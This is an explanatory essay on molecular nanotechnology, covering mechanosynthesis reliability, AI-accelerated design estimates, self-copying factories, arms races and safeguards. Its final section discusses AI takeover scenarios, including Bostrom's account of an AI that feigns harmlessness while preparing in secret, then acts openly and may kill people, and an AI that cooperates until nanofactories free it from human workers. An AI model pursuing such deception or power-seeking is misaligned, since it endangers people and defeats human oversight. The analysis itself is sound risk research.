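For the four carbon operations at the top of the table, the chance that all succeed is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. At 97% per step, 100 steps would all succeed only about one time in twenty. Drexler's arm has about four million atoms, so building one two carbon atoms at a time would take about two million steps. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in three million per step, nearly a hundred thousand times lower than the best failure rate for placing carbon.

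Removing silicon successfully 163 times in a row is weak evidence of reliability at this level, since it is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Errors may be tolerable if the machine can find and repair them. Blue and colleagues did this once, using another tool to remove a stray silicon atom from the surface. A wrong bond buried inside a solid block would be much harder to reach.

The method is also slow because the researchers stop to take an image after each approach. If one transfer took ten minutes, which is only a guess, two million of them would take 38 years. Drexler's arm would place the same number of atoms in four seconds.

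Besides being slow, the process still depends on ordinary chemistry and equipment. Chemists made the tool molecules in ordinary flasks, and each one delivers its carbon only once. The microscope that moves them is an ordinary large machine in a refrigerated vacuum chamber. None of the structures built so far moves or makes anything else. But they show that mechanosynthesis works in practice, which was still in dispute in 2003.

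### The route through proteins

Drexler's preferred path, which he proposed in 1981, avoids this slow start by beginning with protein machines. Cells or ordinary laboratory equipment can make trillions of copies of a protein at once, so nobody has to assemble the first machines one at a time.

For decades the plan was stuck on its first step, designing the proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and researchers could not reliably predict the shape a new chain would fold into. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed this obstacle. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence, and other programs use diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to propose new proteins for a desired shape.

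To work as a machine, a protein needs the right shape, but it also has to move when it should, hold a reactive molecule and let go of it. Engineers had made some progress on this even before AlphaFold. The National Research Council describes a rotary motor from living cells that researchers modified so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. They had added a useful switch to a natural motor, but had not designed the motor itself.

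Drexler expects several more generations of materials and devices after the proteins. Jones's strongest doubt is about the transitions between them, because at some point a wet protein machine has to build parts for diamond machinery that must stay dry. Jones wrote in *Six challenges* that without a concrete proposal he could not see how this would happen. Drexler proposes changing materials gradually, but AI protein design alone does not provide the later steps.

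Experts who agree that the machines may be possible disagree about how to build them. Jones was more optimistic about soft approaches, such as building with DNA, according to notes of a conversation with him (Open Philanthropy, 2014). Drexler also favours starting with soft approaches but wants to move on to hard machines, a plan that Jones does not expect to work. Moriarty had more hope for scanning probes. Both approaches have advanced since then, and they might be combined. For example, a protein or DNA structure could hold many tool molecules in a regular pattern, but it would have to survive the vacuum and cold that the Ottawa experiments needed.

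### Is it mostly thinking?

Forecasts of how long this would take have a poor record. In the mid-1990s Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive by 2010. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on the development path. The investment never came, so that forecast remains untested. The other three experts interviewed expected it to take longer.

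They also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler attributed this to a lack of agreement about whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it, while Jones thought the science was hard. A capable AI could help a great deal by working out a convincing plan if Drexler is right, but if Jones is right, most of the work would remain even with a good plan.

Some people who expect AI to develop nanotechnology quickly accept that human scientists were never close to developing it. They think a million superintelligent AIs could do in a few years what would take people more than a century, because most of the difficulty lies in design. Drexler similarly writes that "design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace".

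By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Computers can check much of the work in both fields automatically. A new mechanosynthesis tool is harder to check, because someone has to make the molecule and test it in a vacuum chamber.

Accurate simulation would avoid many of these tests, but it is expensive. For one of the most trusted methods in quantum chemistry, the amount of computing grows with the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the size multiplies the work by

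2⁷ = 128

With faster simulation methods, computation grows with about the third power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes only eight times the work. However, the errors in these methods can be larger than the energy differences that determine which bond breaks.

In the Ottawa experiments, comparing bond strengths gave the wrong prediction, but simulating the whole movement gave the right one. When the tool pulls away, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated their strengths as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, a difference of about 1%. The slightly weaker silicon bond suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool, but in the experiment it nearly always stayed on the workpiece.

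The modified tool supports the opposing view. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond to 5.488 electronvolts. They expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull a silicon atom out of the surface instead, and this happened in all 163 attempts. When small differences are too hard to calculate, a designer can look for designs with large ones. A superintelligence could search far more of these designs than any human team and add generous safety margins wherever its calculations were doubtful.

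It is harder to say how much AI could do without experiments. In an online argument, an AI researcher imagined 10,000 brilliant scientists who could think for a billion years but had limited computing power and could run no useful experiments. The researcher gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The founder of a nanotechnology company gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

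The comparison is too pessimistic about chemistry. No amount of thought reveals a hidden number of fingers, but physicists already know the equations that govern how atoms bond, so the scientists mostly lack computing power. The comparison fits practical work better, because scientists cannot learn from the equations which impurities are in a particular vacuum chamber, or how often a particular microscope tip will break. Moriarty's group lost ten months to a problem of this kind.

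People on both sides of the argument cite AlphaFold. It shows that AI can find a shortcut for a problem that looked hopeless to simulate directly. But it was trained on a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no similar collection exists for diamond machine parts. An AI would have to create one or find a method that needs much less data.

### Putting numbers on the delay

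In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI complained that hardly anyone was trying to estimate how long AI would take to develop such machines. Its essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, as expecting "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after AI takes over the work of inventing new technologies. The essay divides such forecasts into two claims. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all AI research. The second, which has received far less study, is that enough brilliant AI workers could then develop almost anything in a few years.

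Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

The essay identifies only one public example, Binder's calculation of how quickly robots could expand a solar power system. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but GDP estimates don't show when a nanofactory would arrive. Others point to how fast living things multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can grow quickly but provides little evidence about how long it takes to invent them.

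Epoch AI defends calculations about technologies that do not yet exist against the objection that they are worthless by citing two successful predictions. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these successes and that there may be many forgotten failures. Both men also predicted what was possible rather than when it would happen, whereas the method's third step requires a time estimate.

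The other main objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that one can start by modeling something weaker, such as a billion AIs as good as the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology in a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they would need 30 years, however, a superintelligence might still find a shorter way. The estimate would then show which steps it had to shorten.

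A simple version for nanotechnology might look like this:

total time = human thinking time ÷ AI speed-up + rounds of experiment × time per round

Suppose that people would need 20 years of thinking and 200 rounds of experiments to develop such machines. Each round takes a month, and the researchers need its result before they can design the next one. These numbers are invented to illustrate which assumptions matter.

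| Assumption | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 20 years | 17 years | 37 years |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 10 weeks | 17 years | 17 years |
| Each round also takes only a week | 10 weeks | 4 years | 4 years |
| Only 20 rounds are needed | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 months |

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people would cut the total from 37 years to 17, but one that thinks a thousand times faster would save only about nine more weeks. Most of the remaining gain would come from faster laboratory work and fewer rounds. Robots might speed up the laboratory work. Reducing the number of rounds would require better predictions, which a superintelligence might be able to make even if a large number of fast human-level AIs could not.

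Extra laboratories help when experiments do not depend on each other. For example, to show that a tool fails less than once in three million attempts, researchers would need about nine million successes in a row. At ten minutes per attempt, that would take one microscope more than 160 years, but a thousand microscopes could finish in two months. Researchers would first have to build those microscopes, unless the early molecular machines could already test one another.

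## Could one group break away from the world economy and outgrow it?

The first group to finish that work would own a machine that can build copies of itself. The group could sell what the machines make, as most inventors do, or stop trading and use them to build more copies. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the second option on a blog in late 2008, in posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

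### Why Engelbart's tools did not take over

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

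Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because so little of the progress he relied on was his own. If a firm makes only 1% of the progress it uses, and then becomes 50% better at making progress, its overall rate rises by

1% × 50% = 0.5%

which is easily lost in the noise. A firm that made 90% of the progress it used would gain 45% from the same improvement.

The difference grows when improvements lead to further improvements. Suppose each gain makes possible another gain k times as large, which makes possible another, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

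1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

so the process adds something and then dies away. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky took this idea from nuclear chain reactions, where k is the number of new fissions that each fission causes. To use invented numbers, suppose k would be 1.2 for a group that made everything itself. A group that made 90% of its inputs would have a k of 1.08 and would take off. A group that made 1% would have a k of 0.012, and each gain would bring only about 1.2% more behind it.

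On this account, a group has to absorb most of its supply chain to achieve runaway gains, but that isn't enough. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart would have failed even with his own chip plant and power station, because the gains from using computers to make better computers are too small. He gave no estimate of k for nanotechnology.

A nanotechnology group could also grow without improving its designs, because a factory that copies itself adds to the stock of machines. But better designs still depend on research, and a group with 1% of the world's scientists would get most of its new ideas from the other 99%, even if it made all its own parts.

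### Hanson's case for staying in the economy

Hanson had written a reply years before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001), first drafted in 1999. He claimed that people who think about future technology tend to expect far too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. He suspected that they unconsciously picture the small tribes in which humans evolved, which made nearly everything they needed. Modern wealth comes instead from factories that assemble goods from parts made far away, and from specialists who work close together, which makes them much better at improving their specialty. The world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, while small, isolated regions had grown more slowly.

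Hanson also estimated how much of the economy nanotechnology would affect directly. Manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, including about 5% for physical capital, and control over atoms would make only that 5% cheaper. To cut the remaining cost, a factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without workers, which he thought would need far more advanced artificial intelligence than existed in 2001. Even if manufacturing became free and all its workers and other resources moved to other work, total output would rise only once, by 15/85 or about 18%.

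That requirement looks closer to being met than it did in 2001. The 18% also understates how much a self-copying factory could help a group that wanted power, because GDP measures everything people pay for, including haircuts, rent and lawsuits. An army needs a much narrower range of things, and enough self-copying factories could give it a thousand times as many of them.

Hanson argued that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade also improve and stay well ahead of them. He did not say self-sufficiency was physically impossible.

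Whether a trading group stays ahead of an isolated one depends on its suppliers. Suppose a nanofactory takes ten days to double when it makes everything itself, and eight days when it can buy the parts that are hardest to make from specialists. After 80 days the isolated group will have grown 2⁸ or 256 times, and the trading group 2¹⁰ or 1,024 times, making the trading group four times as large. But the specialists' output would also have to double every eight days. Ordinary firms whose output doubles every fifteen years could not supply a thousand times as many parts in 80 days, so the trading group would soon have to slow down or make the parts itself. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if many groups have fast machines and can specialise, but much weaker for the first group to have them.

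### Would production become local?

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that the incentive to automate a nanofactory would be enormous because, like a computer chip, it performs far too many operations for people to watch. He agreed that automation would probably come in stages, with human operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems no longer needed operators. Hanson accepted this but pointed out that an automated factory need not be self-sufficient. Different groups might automate different stages of production and ship parts to each other.

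Yudkowsky then offered computers as a comparison. A typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to a specialised machine elsewhere, even though sending data cost almost nothing. This example is much weaker today, because cheap data transfer has led phones and laptops to send much of their hardest work to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

Hanson had warned against such comparisons in *Whither Manufacturing?*, another post from the debate. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculation was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of sharing, and customers bought personal computers although each calculation cost more. Hanson thought that people who expected a nanofactory in every home had learned too much from this one case. Big plants have a real advantage with bulk materials, because a plant's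 capacity grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface:

cost ∝ capacity^(2/3)

By this rule, a plant with a thousandth of the capacity costs a hundredth as much, so each tonne of output needs ten times the investment. The rule would favour large plants for purifying feedstock. It matters less for assembly, since a nanofactory twice as big mostly contains twice as many arms.

He added that manufacturers often do not really know how they achieve their quality. Some of the knowledge is in the habits of experienced workers, and people cannot program a machine to follow steps they have not identified. But governments sometimes support local plants to avoid depending on foreigners, so a state might want a self-sufficient factory even if trade would be cheaper.

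Yudkowsky had no objection to most of the post. He suggested that small standard blocks that can rearrange themselves on demand could meet many needs, which would make production more local and design more global. A group could then do without foreign parts but still depend on foreign designs.

### Hanson's concession about self-copying factories

In a paper written before the debate, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson described five steps, each of which adds an assumption to those before it:

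1. Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers replaced most special signal processors.
3. Small plants in or near homes do most manufacturing.
4. The plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, like home computers.
5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson considered the less radical scenarios more likely. General-purpose plants, for example, would use more time, energy and material than specialised ones, so they would be competitive only if their savings on design and retooling outweighed this extra use. By the fourth step, most of a product's cost would come from design, marketing and regulation, as it already did for music and software.

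At the fifth step he accepted much of what Yudkowsky later argued. Self-copying could give the first company or military power to achieve it a large, sudden cost advantage, and this could be destabilising. The size of the advantage would depend on how cheap production had already become. If a missile cost $1 million by older methods and $10,000 from a self-copying factory, the factory's owner could afford a hundred times as many missiles as a rival with the same budget. If ordinary automation had already cut the older cost to $20,000, the owner could afford only twice as many. The suddenness of the advantage would depend on the copying time, the length of the lead and whether useful designs were ready.

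The two men therefore disagreed more about whether a self-copying factory would appear in an unprepared world than about what it could do. Hanson thought that manufacturing might just keep becoming more precise and automated. Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, had objected to this kind of gradual picture because some technologies can improve much faster than others. Computers improved rapidly with the transistor, and could not have done so with vacuum tubes. But rapid progress need not stay with one group. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, licensed it to dozens of other companies, and the gains spread across the industry.

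### What is a week's lead worth?

If two groups have identical machines and both keep doubling, the leader's advantage is

leader's stock ÷ rival's stock = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2¹⁶⁸, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰ | A number with over 2,600 digits |
| One week | 2 | 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| One year | 1.013 | 2 |

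The figures for hourly doubling are physically meaningless. A milligram of machines that doubled 168 times would weigh over a hundred times as much as the Milky Way. Solar-powered machines would run short of sunlight after about 60 doublings, by the estimates given earlier, even if they could use all the land on Earth.

A leader that kept to its own territory would run short of sunlight sooner. Suppose it has 1% of the world's land, and a rival with an equal area starts a week later. After about 53 doublings, or a little over two days, the leader is using all its sunlight and can add only about 2,300 tonnes of machines per second. It has nearly a billion tonnes when the rival starts. But the rival reaches its own sunlight limit about two days later and then adds machines at the same rate. Thirty days after the leader began, it is only about a third larger than the rival.

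At this speed, a week's lead is therefore overwhelming for several days but modest after a month. To make it permanent, the leader would have to act while the gap was still wide, either by seizing the rival's land or by stopping the rival from building.

If production capacity doubles every week, a one-week lead makes the leader twice as large as a rival with the same machines, and rivals today often differ by more than that. If capacity doubles every year, a one-week lead gives an advantage smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of a country's output. With weekly doubling, a year's lead would put a group far ahead of other nanotechnology groups, but it could still be smaller than the existing economy. One milligram doubling every week for a year would become about 4.5 million tonnes, less than the world's steelworks produce in a day.

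Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts figures on the larger task. The essay is about AI rather than nanotechnology, but one of its cases is a company that tries to outgrow everyone before it loses a temporary lead. The company begins with $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If it has nine months, its capital must double every month:

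$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would reach only about $1.7 trillion with a doubling time of one year, Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI can match human workers. According to a later note in the essay, sufficiently fast doubling is more plausible. If all the company's capital could double every 16 days, as fast as Binder's long-distance solar power system, it would pass $400 trillion in under five months.

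For countries, the essay considers what happens when growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries with the same doubling time keep the same relative size. Under the faster kind, output follows

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k here is a constant that sets the pace. Take two blocs that do not trade, one starting at 60 and the other at 40. As the larger one's output heads towards infinity, the smaller one reaches only 120. Real output would hit some limit first, but by then the gap could be huge.

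A country with 25% of world output could not break away and outgrow the rest if the other 75% had the same technology and traded freely among themselves, because trade would make them in effect one larger economy. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output, and would have to accept slower growth at first, while it replaced its former imports. If only one group had fast nanotechnology machines, it would not need to start with half of world output, because the others could not match its doubling time even by pooling all their resources.

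A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that even a small nation could outgrow the others if it had a long enough lead and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Nanotechnology could remove the threat of an embargo, because a group that made its own inputs would need few imports, but the group would still be open to attack.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals can copy a leader's technology by stealing files, hiring away staff and taking products apart. A self-copying factory would be particularly hard to protect. A stolen computer chip cannot make more chips, but a thief who steals one working replicator may have everything needed to make a billion, without relying on suppliers any more than the original owner does.

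### Yudkowsky's own doubts

Yudkowsky raised the example of a one-week lead, citing Freitas's two-day figure, but then argued against it. To govern anyone, a group with a vast number of copying machines would also need fusion weapons, "surveillance bacteria" or something similar, which people would have to design. A week might be far too short for that unless the rest of the world had already published designs for tested weapons that the group could build.

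In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson replied to people who hoped to live independently on their own land with free nanotechnology designs. He doubted that such designs would be much use. He suggested that public designs might be much worse than private ones, and that public defence systems might be nowhere near good enough.

Yudkowsky expected design to stay slow because of debugging. He thought that *Nanosystems* made suitably cautious assumptions except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails immediately, visibly and without side effects. Debugging can be hard even in software, where programmers control every bit in the computer and copying a finished program costs almost nothing. It has still taken millions of programmers to make the world's software work.

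Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and test and two years to manufacture in quantity. A nanofactory that cut the manufacturing time to two days would reduce the total from seven years to about five. Faster prototypes would also shorten testing, but the manufacturing lead would become decisive only if design sped up too, which AI might make possible.

Rivals would also be close behind. Machines can make some of their own parts before they can make all of them, so Yudkowsky pictured 25 countries advancing through the intermediate stages together, sharing some results and hiding others. They would keep their nuclear missiles throughout, which would deter attacks with crude nanotechnology. He was willing to believe that no country would ever get a sudden advantage.

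He did not find this very reassuring, because the peaceful scenario depends on many details, any of which could go wrong. It might fail even before anyone had built the machines. He asked what would become of mutual assured destruction if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-copying nanotechnology within a year. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent that soon might be tempted to use its weapons before then.

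### Do races become less stable?

Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as the competitors absorb their own supply chains, a point he considered more important than nanotechnology. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because nobody there could have made another. A nanofactory sent back with a library of finished designs might be enough, since a shortage of factories would not hold its owner back.

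His other example was a battery that works 50% better in the laboratory. Today such news seldom has military consequences, because somebody has to build a factory before anyone can use the battery. With nanofactories, a defence chief might learn that a rival would have the new battery in all its weapons within five minutes.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each side replaces its weapons at a steady rate once it has a new design, and one side gets the design a week before the other. If replacement takes five years, then while both are at work, the leader is ahead by

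7 days ÷ 1,825 days = 0.4% of its arsenal

If replacement takes one day, the leader finishes re-equipping six days before its rival begins. The head start is the same in both cases, but fast production lets the leader use all of it.

Fast production also helps the side that is behind, because it too can re-equip in a day once it gets the design. The leader therefore keeps its advantage only while the design stays secret. A race would become less stable if producing weapons sped up more than copying designs, but might not if designs leaked within hours.

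The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is mixed evidence on whether a technological lead allows one group to take over. It lasted from 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not take control of the world. One reason was slow production, which left the country with only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A nanofactory might remove this obstacle for many kinds of weapon, though it could not make uranium. Another reason was that American leaders chose not to use their bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and faster production alone would not have changed that decision.

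Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, doubt that a nanotechnology arms race is inevitable, because only ten of roughly 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons and only two of those ran an open-ended race. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large, expensive plants, while the fear about nanotechnology is that it would make powerful weapons cheap for everyone.

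They also expect most states to want precise weapons that do limited damage, as many already do. If nanotechnology made these cheap, the nuclear powers might be more willing to disarm. Disarmament would reduce the danger of nuclear war but also remove the deterrent on which Yudkowsky's peaceful scenario partly relies. Umbrello and Baum add that countries are more likely to use precision weapons than nuclear ones.

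Beliefs could matter as much as manufacturing capacity. In his post *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that people can describe any big new technology as a fight to the finish, and that this description can be self-fulfilling. If a powerful group believes its opponents want total victory, it stops sharing and puts everything into winning, which gives its opponents good reason to do the same. He thought governments already tended to overrate the benefits of being first.

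Yudkowsky replied by dividing technologies into three kinds. With the first, no group pulls far ahead even without sharing. With the second, a group that keeps its gains secret can outgrow everyone else, but not if all groups share their gains. With the third and most dangerous kind, one group may get the chance to take over regardless of any agreements. He placed nanotechnology "probably" in the second category and AI in the third.

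If he was right about nanotechnology, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the leading groups trusted each other. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes how that trust could fail. Commercial rivals keep their work secret, their governments then keep it secret for military reasons, and the technology arrives during an arms race in which each side quietly plans to strike first.

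### Safeguards

One proposal is to build factories that cannot copy themselves without outside help. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed already works this way, because it needs specially made molecules and instructions sent by sound. Neil Jacobstein's guidelines for the Foresight Institute would also rule out machines that can replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A government could license one supplier of an ingredient the factories need to copy themselves, so that anyone who stole a factory could not copy it.

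This safeguard protects best against accidents, thieves and ordinary customers. It does little to restrain the first developer, who knows how to make the missing ingredient. A general-purpose factory could also make parts for a second factory that lacks the restriction, unless its controls prevented that. A state that wanted independence from suppliers would want to remove the safeguard.

A group's rapid economic growth would be easier to detect than its production of weapons. Building a million tonnes of machines from carbon dioxide in a month would take about 13 gigawatts, at the minimum energy of 33 megajoules per kilogram. At 50 watts per square metre, the solar collectors would cover about 255 square kilometres and be easy to see by satellite. A tonne of very small weapons might be enough to do great harm, and building it in a month would take only about 13 kilowatts, which the panels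 on a few large roofs could supply.

Umbrello and Baum associate this problem mainly with terrorists and rogue states, whose arsenals could become smaller and easier to hide. They also expect nanotechnology to provide better sensors, which could find hidden weapons and check whether countries are keeping to treaties. The same sensors could help a government spy on its own population. In the worst case, they might help sustain an oppressive world government, which would have no outside competitors to bring it down. Inspectors can watch a few large plants much more easily than a machine in every basement, so a group that became independent through local production would also be harder to monitor.

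International control is the most common recommendation. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix warn of a fast arms race that ends in global war, and say that some form of international regulation may be necessary. They regard the speed of development as a major variable, because faster development would give governments less time to agree. Umbrello and Baum think that existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could cover some products of nanotechnology, and that countries could negotiate new ones for the rest, as they have tried to do for autonomous weapons.

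The record of such treaties is uneven. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a very large secret programme for years. Biological weapons, like nanotechnology, are hard to inspect for because a small laboratory can make them and much of the equipment has peaceful uses.

Countries might instead develop the technology together, so that nobody had a lead to exploit. This follows from Yudkowsky's middle category. But when he discussed sharing in a race to copy human minds into computers, he pointed out that each partner would have to trust all the others not to hold back a trick that made their own system ten times faster. With nanotechnology, a hidden improvement that cut the doubling time from ten days to nine would double its owner's size relative to its partners in three months.

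No published assessment reaches a firm conclusion about the overall danger. Umbrello and Baum found the military effects too complex to quantify, but tentatively expected them to be beneficial, because few groups want to cause global destruction and better surveillance might stop those that do. They added that any research programme should be accompanied by effective governance. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) criticises earlier work for concentrating on the most futuristic version of the technology, and aims to guide research on regulation by starting from the technology's present state.

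The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that hardly anyone is trying to influence how the technology develops. It treats the problem as less urgent than others because there is also little investment in building the technology. But waiting has a drawback. Umbrello and Baum point out that a field is easiest to influence while it is small, before laboratories and careers depend on it, although that is also when people know least about the technology.

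## What part does nanotechnology play in scenarios of AI takeover?

Yudkowsky doubted that a country with a week's lead in nanotechnology could take over the world, mainly because people would still have to design and debug its weapons. A superintelligence might do that work much faster. It would also have uses for a nanofactory beyond weapons, because an AI relies on people to generate its electricity, repair its computers and make its chips.

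In these scenarios, nanotechnology lets an AI that thinks very fast act almost as fast, and it frees the AI from needing human workers, power stations and chip factories. An AI could get one benefit without the other, because fast machines could still need human-made parts, and machines that made all their own parts could still be slow.

### A day that lasts 27 years

According to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a person on existing computer hardware. If it had to wait one day for a delivery, it would have

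1 day × 10,000 = 10,000 days, or about 27 years

in which to think. The table applies the same calculation to other delays. Its last column uses a speed-up of a million, which Yudkowsky (2008) assumed in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

| Event | Real time | Thinking time at 10,000× | Thinking time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm places one atom | 1 microsecond | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |
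| A factory robot finishes one cycle | 10 seconds | 28 hours | 4 months |
| Drexler's nanofactory makes its own weight | 1 hour | 14 months | 114 years |
| A parcel arrives | 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| Builders finish a chip plant | 3 years | 30,000 years | 3 million years |

Only the molecular arm is fast enough to keep up with the AI. A nanofactory that could copy itself in an hour would still seem slow to the AI, though much less slow than a chip plant.

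The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the same mismatch in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, he suggested that a very fast mind might cope with a slow world by having a tiny body or living in a virtual one. By the scaling law for small machines, a mind 10,000 times faster than ours would find an arm a tenth of a millimetre long about as responsive as we find our own. For a mind a million times faster, the arm would have to be a thousandth of a millimetre long, still ten times as long as Drexler's.

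These speed-ups are projections for machines that nobody has built. Bostrom points out that electronic components can work ten million times faster than neurons, but a computer may need many more steps than a brain to complete one thought, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster. Extra thinking time also becomes less useful when the AI is waiting for a result. If it has already spent a year considering what an experiment might show, it may gain little from another 26 years.

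An AI also doesn't have to mind waiting, because a delay hurts it only if something can go wrong in the meantime, such as people discovering its plans or another laboratory finishing a rival AI. Even without nanotechnology, the difference in speed may be more dangerous to the AI's opponents, because a government that took a day to answer a move would give the AI the equivalent of 27 years to prepare the next one.

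### Who keeps the power on?

The second use of nanotechnology, replacing human workers, matters more if the AI is patient. An AI that attacked people while it still needed them would soon lose the electricity grid, and it could not replace its chips, which come from suppliers all over the world. An AI that planned ahead would therefore cooperate until it could do without human workers. A nanofactory that made solar cells and computers might make that possible much sooner.

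Bostrom's takeover scenario has a turning point of this kind. *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the reading group, describes how researchers first build an AI that helps improve itself, which then becomes the main source of its own improvement. The AI next prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing people so that they cannot resist.

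Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI has one of these only if it is far better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. Nanotechnology would come from the superpower of inventing technology. Persuasion, hacking and money work through computers and institutions that people already run, so they could give an AI great power without making it independent of people.

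People can sometimes take back power that depends on their cooperation. The reading group discussed an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. One member replied that governments would close the stock markets before that happened, and that buyers would then have to sign for shares in person. The AI's shares would be worth something only while people honoured them, whereas a solar-powered factory that made its own parts would keep running without people's approval.

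The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether more intelligence would bring so much more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps, he wrote, a supercomputer would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Nanotechnology is one answer to Davis, since it would turn good designs directly into physical power. But this depends on whether the AI can get from the design to a working machine, and that step is disputed.

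### In 1999 AI was the rescue plan

Yudkowsky originally saw nanotechnology as the threat and AI as the protection against it. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted programmers to build a self-improving AI before that could happen, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

People sometimes quote a forecast he made that year as predicting a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. His actual words, which survive in a reply to his mailing-list message of March 1999, are slightly different. His "most realistic" estimate was that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and 2003 was the earliest date he thought possible. He expected self-improving AI in about 2020 and gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". Some later accounts report this as a 70% chance of extinction from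 nanotechnology. In the message, he did not attribute the whole 70% to one cause, though nanotechnology was clearly his main worry.

In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, from August 1999, he wrote that he was worried about "deliberately developed weapons". He was not thinking of an accident with gray goo.

Den Otter, who replied to Yudkowsky in March, thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He described nanotechnology as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and considered a mind far beyond human intelligence the greater threat. He proposed leaving for Mars. Yudkowsky later came to a similar view of the relative dangers.

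In another message from August 1999, Yudkowsky imagined a self-improving AI connected through the internet to a nanotechnology laboratory, and predicted it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He meant this hopefully, because the AI would arrive before the weapons. By 2008 he was describing almost the same events as a possible disaster, because he now thought building an AI with good intentions was an extremely difficult technical problem.

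The predicted war did not happen, and nobody built a nanofactory. This is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology, but weaker evidence against his later scenario, in which human engineers never succeed and an AI builds the machines instead. Still, the machines proved harder to build than he expected, and they might also be harder for an AI to build than he expects.

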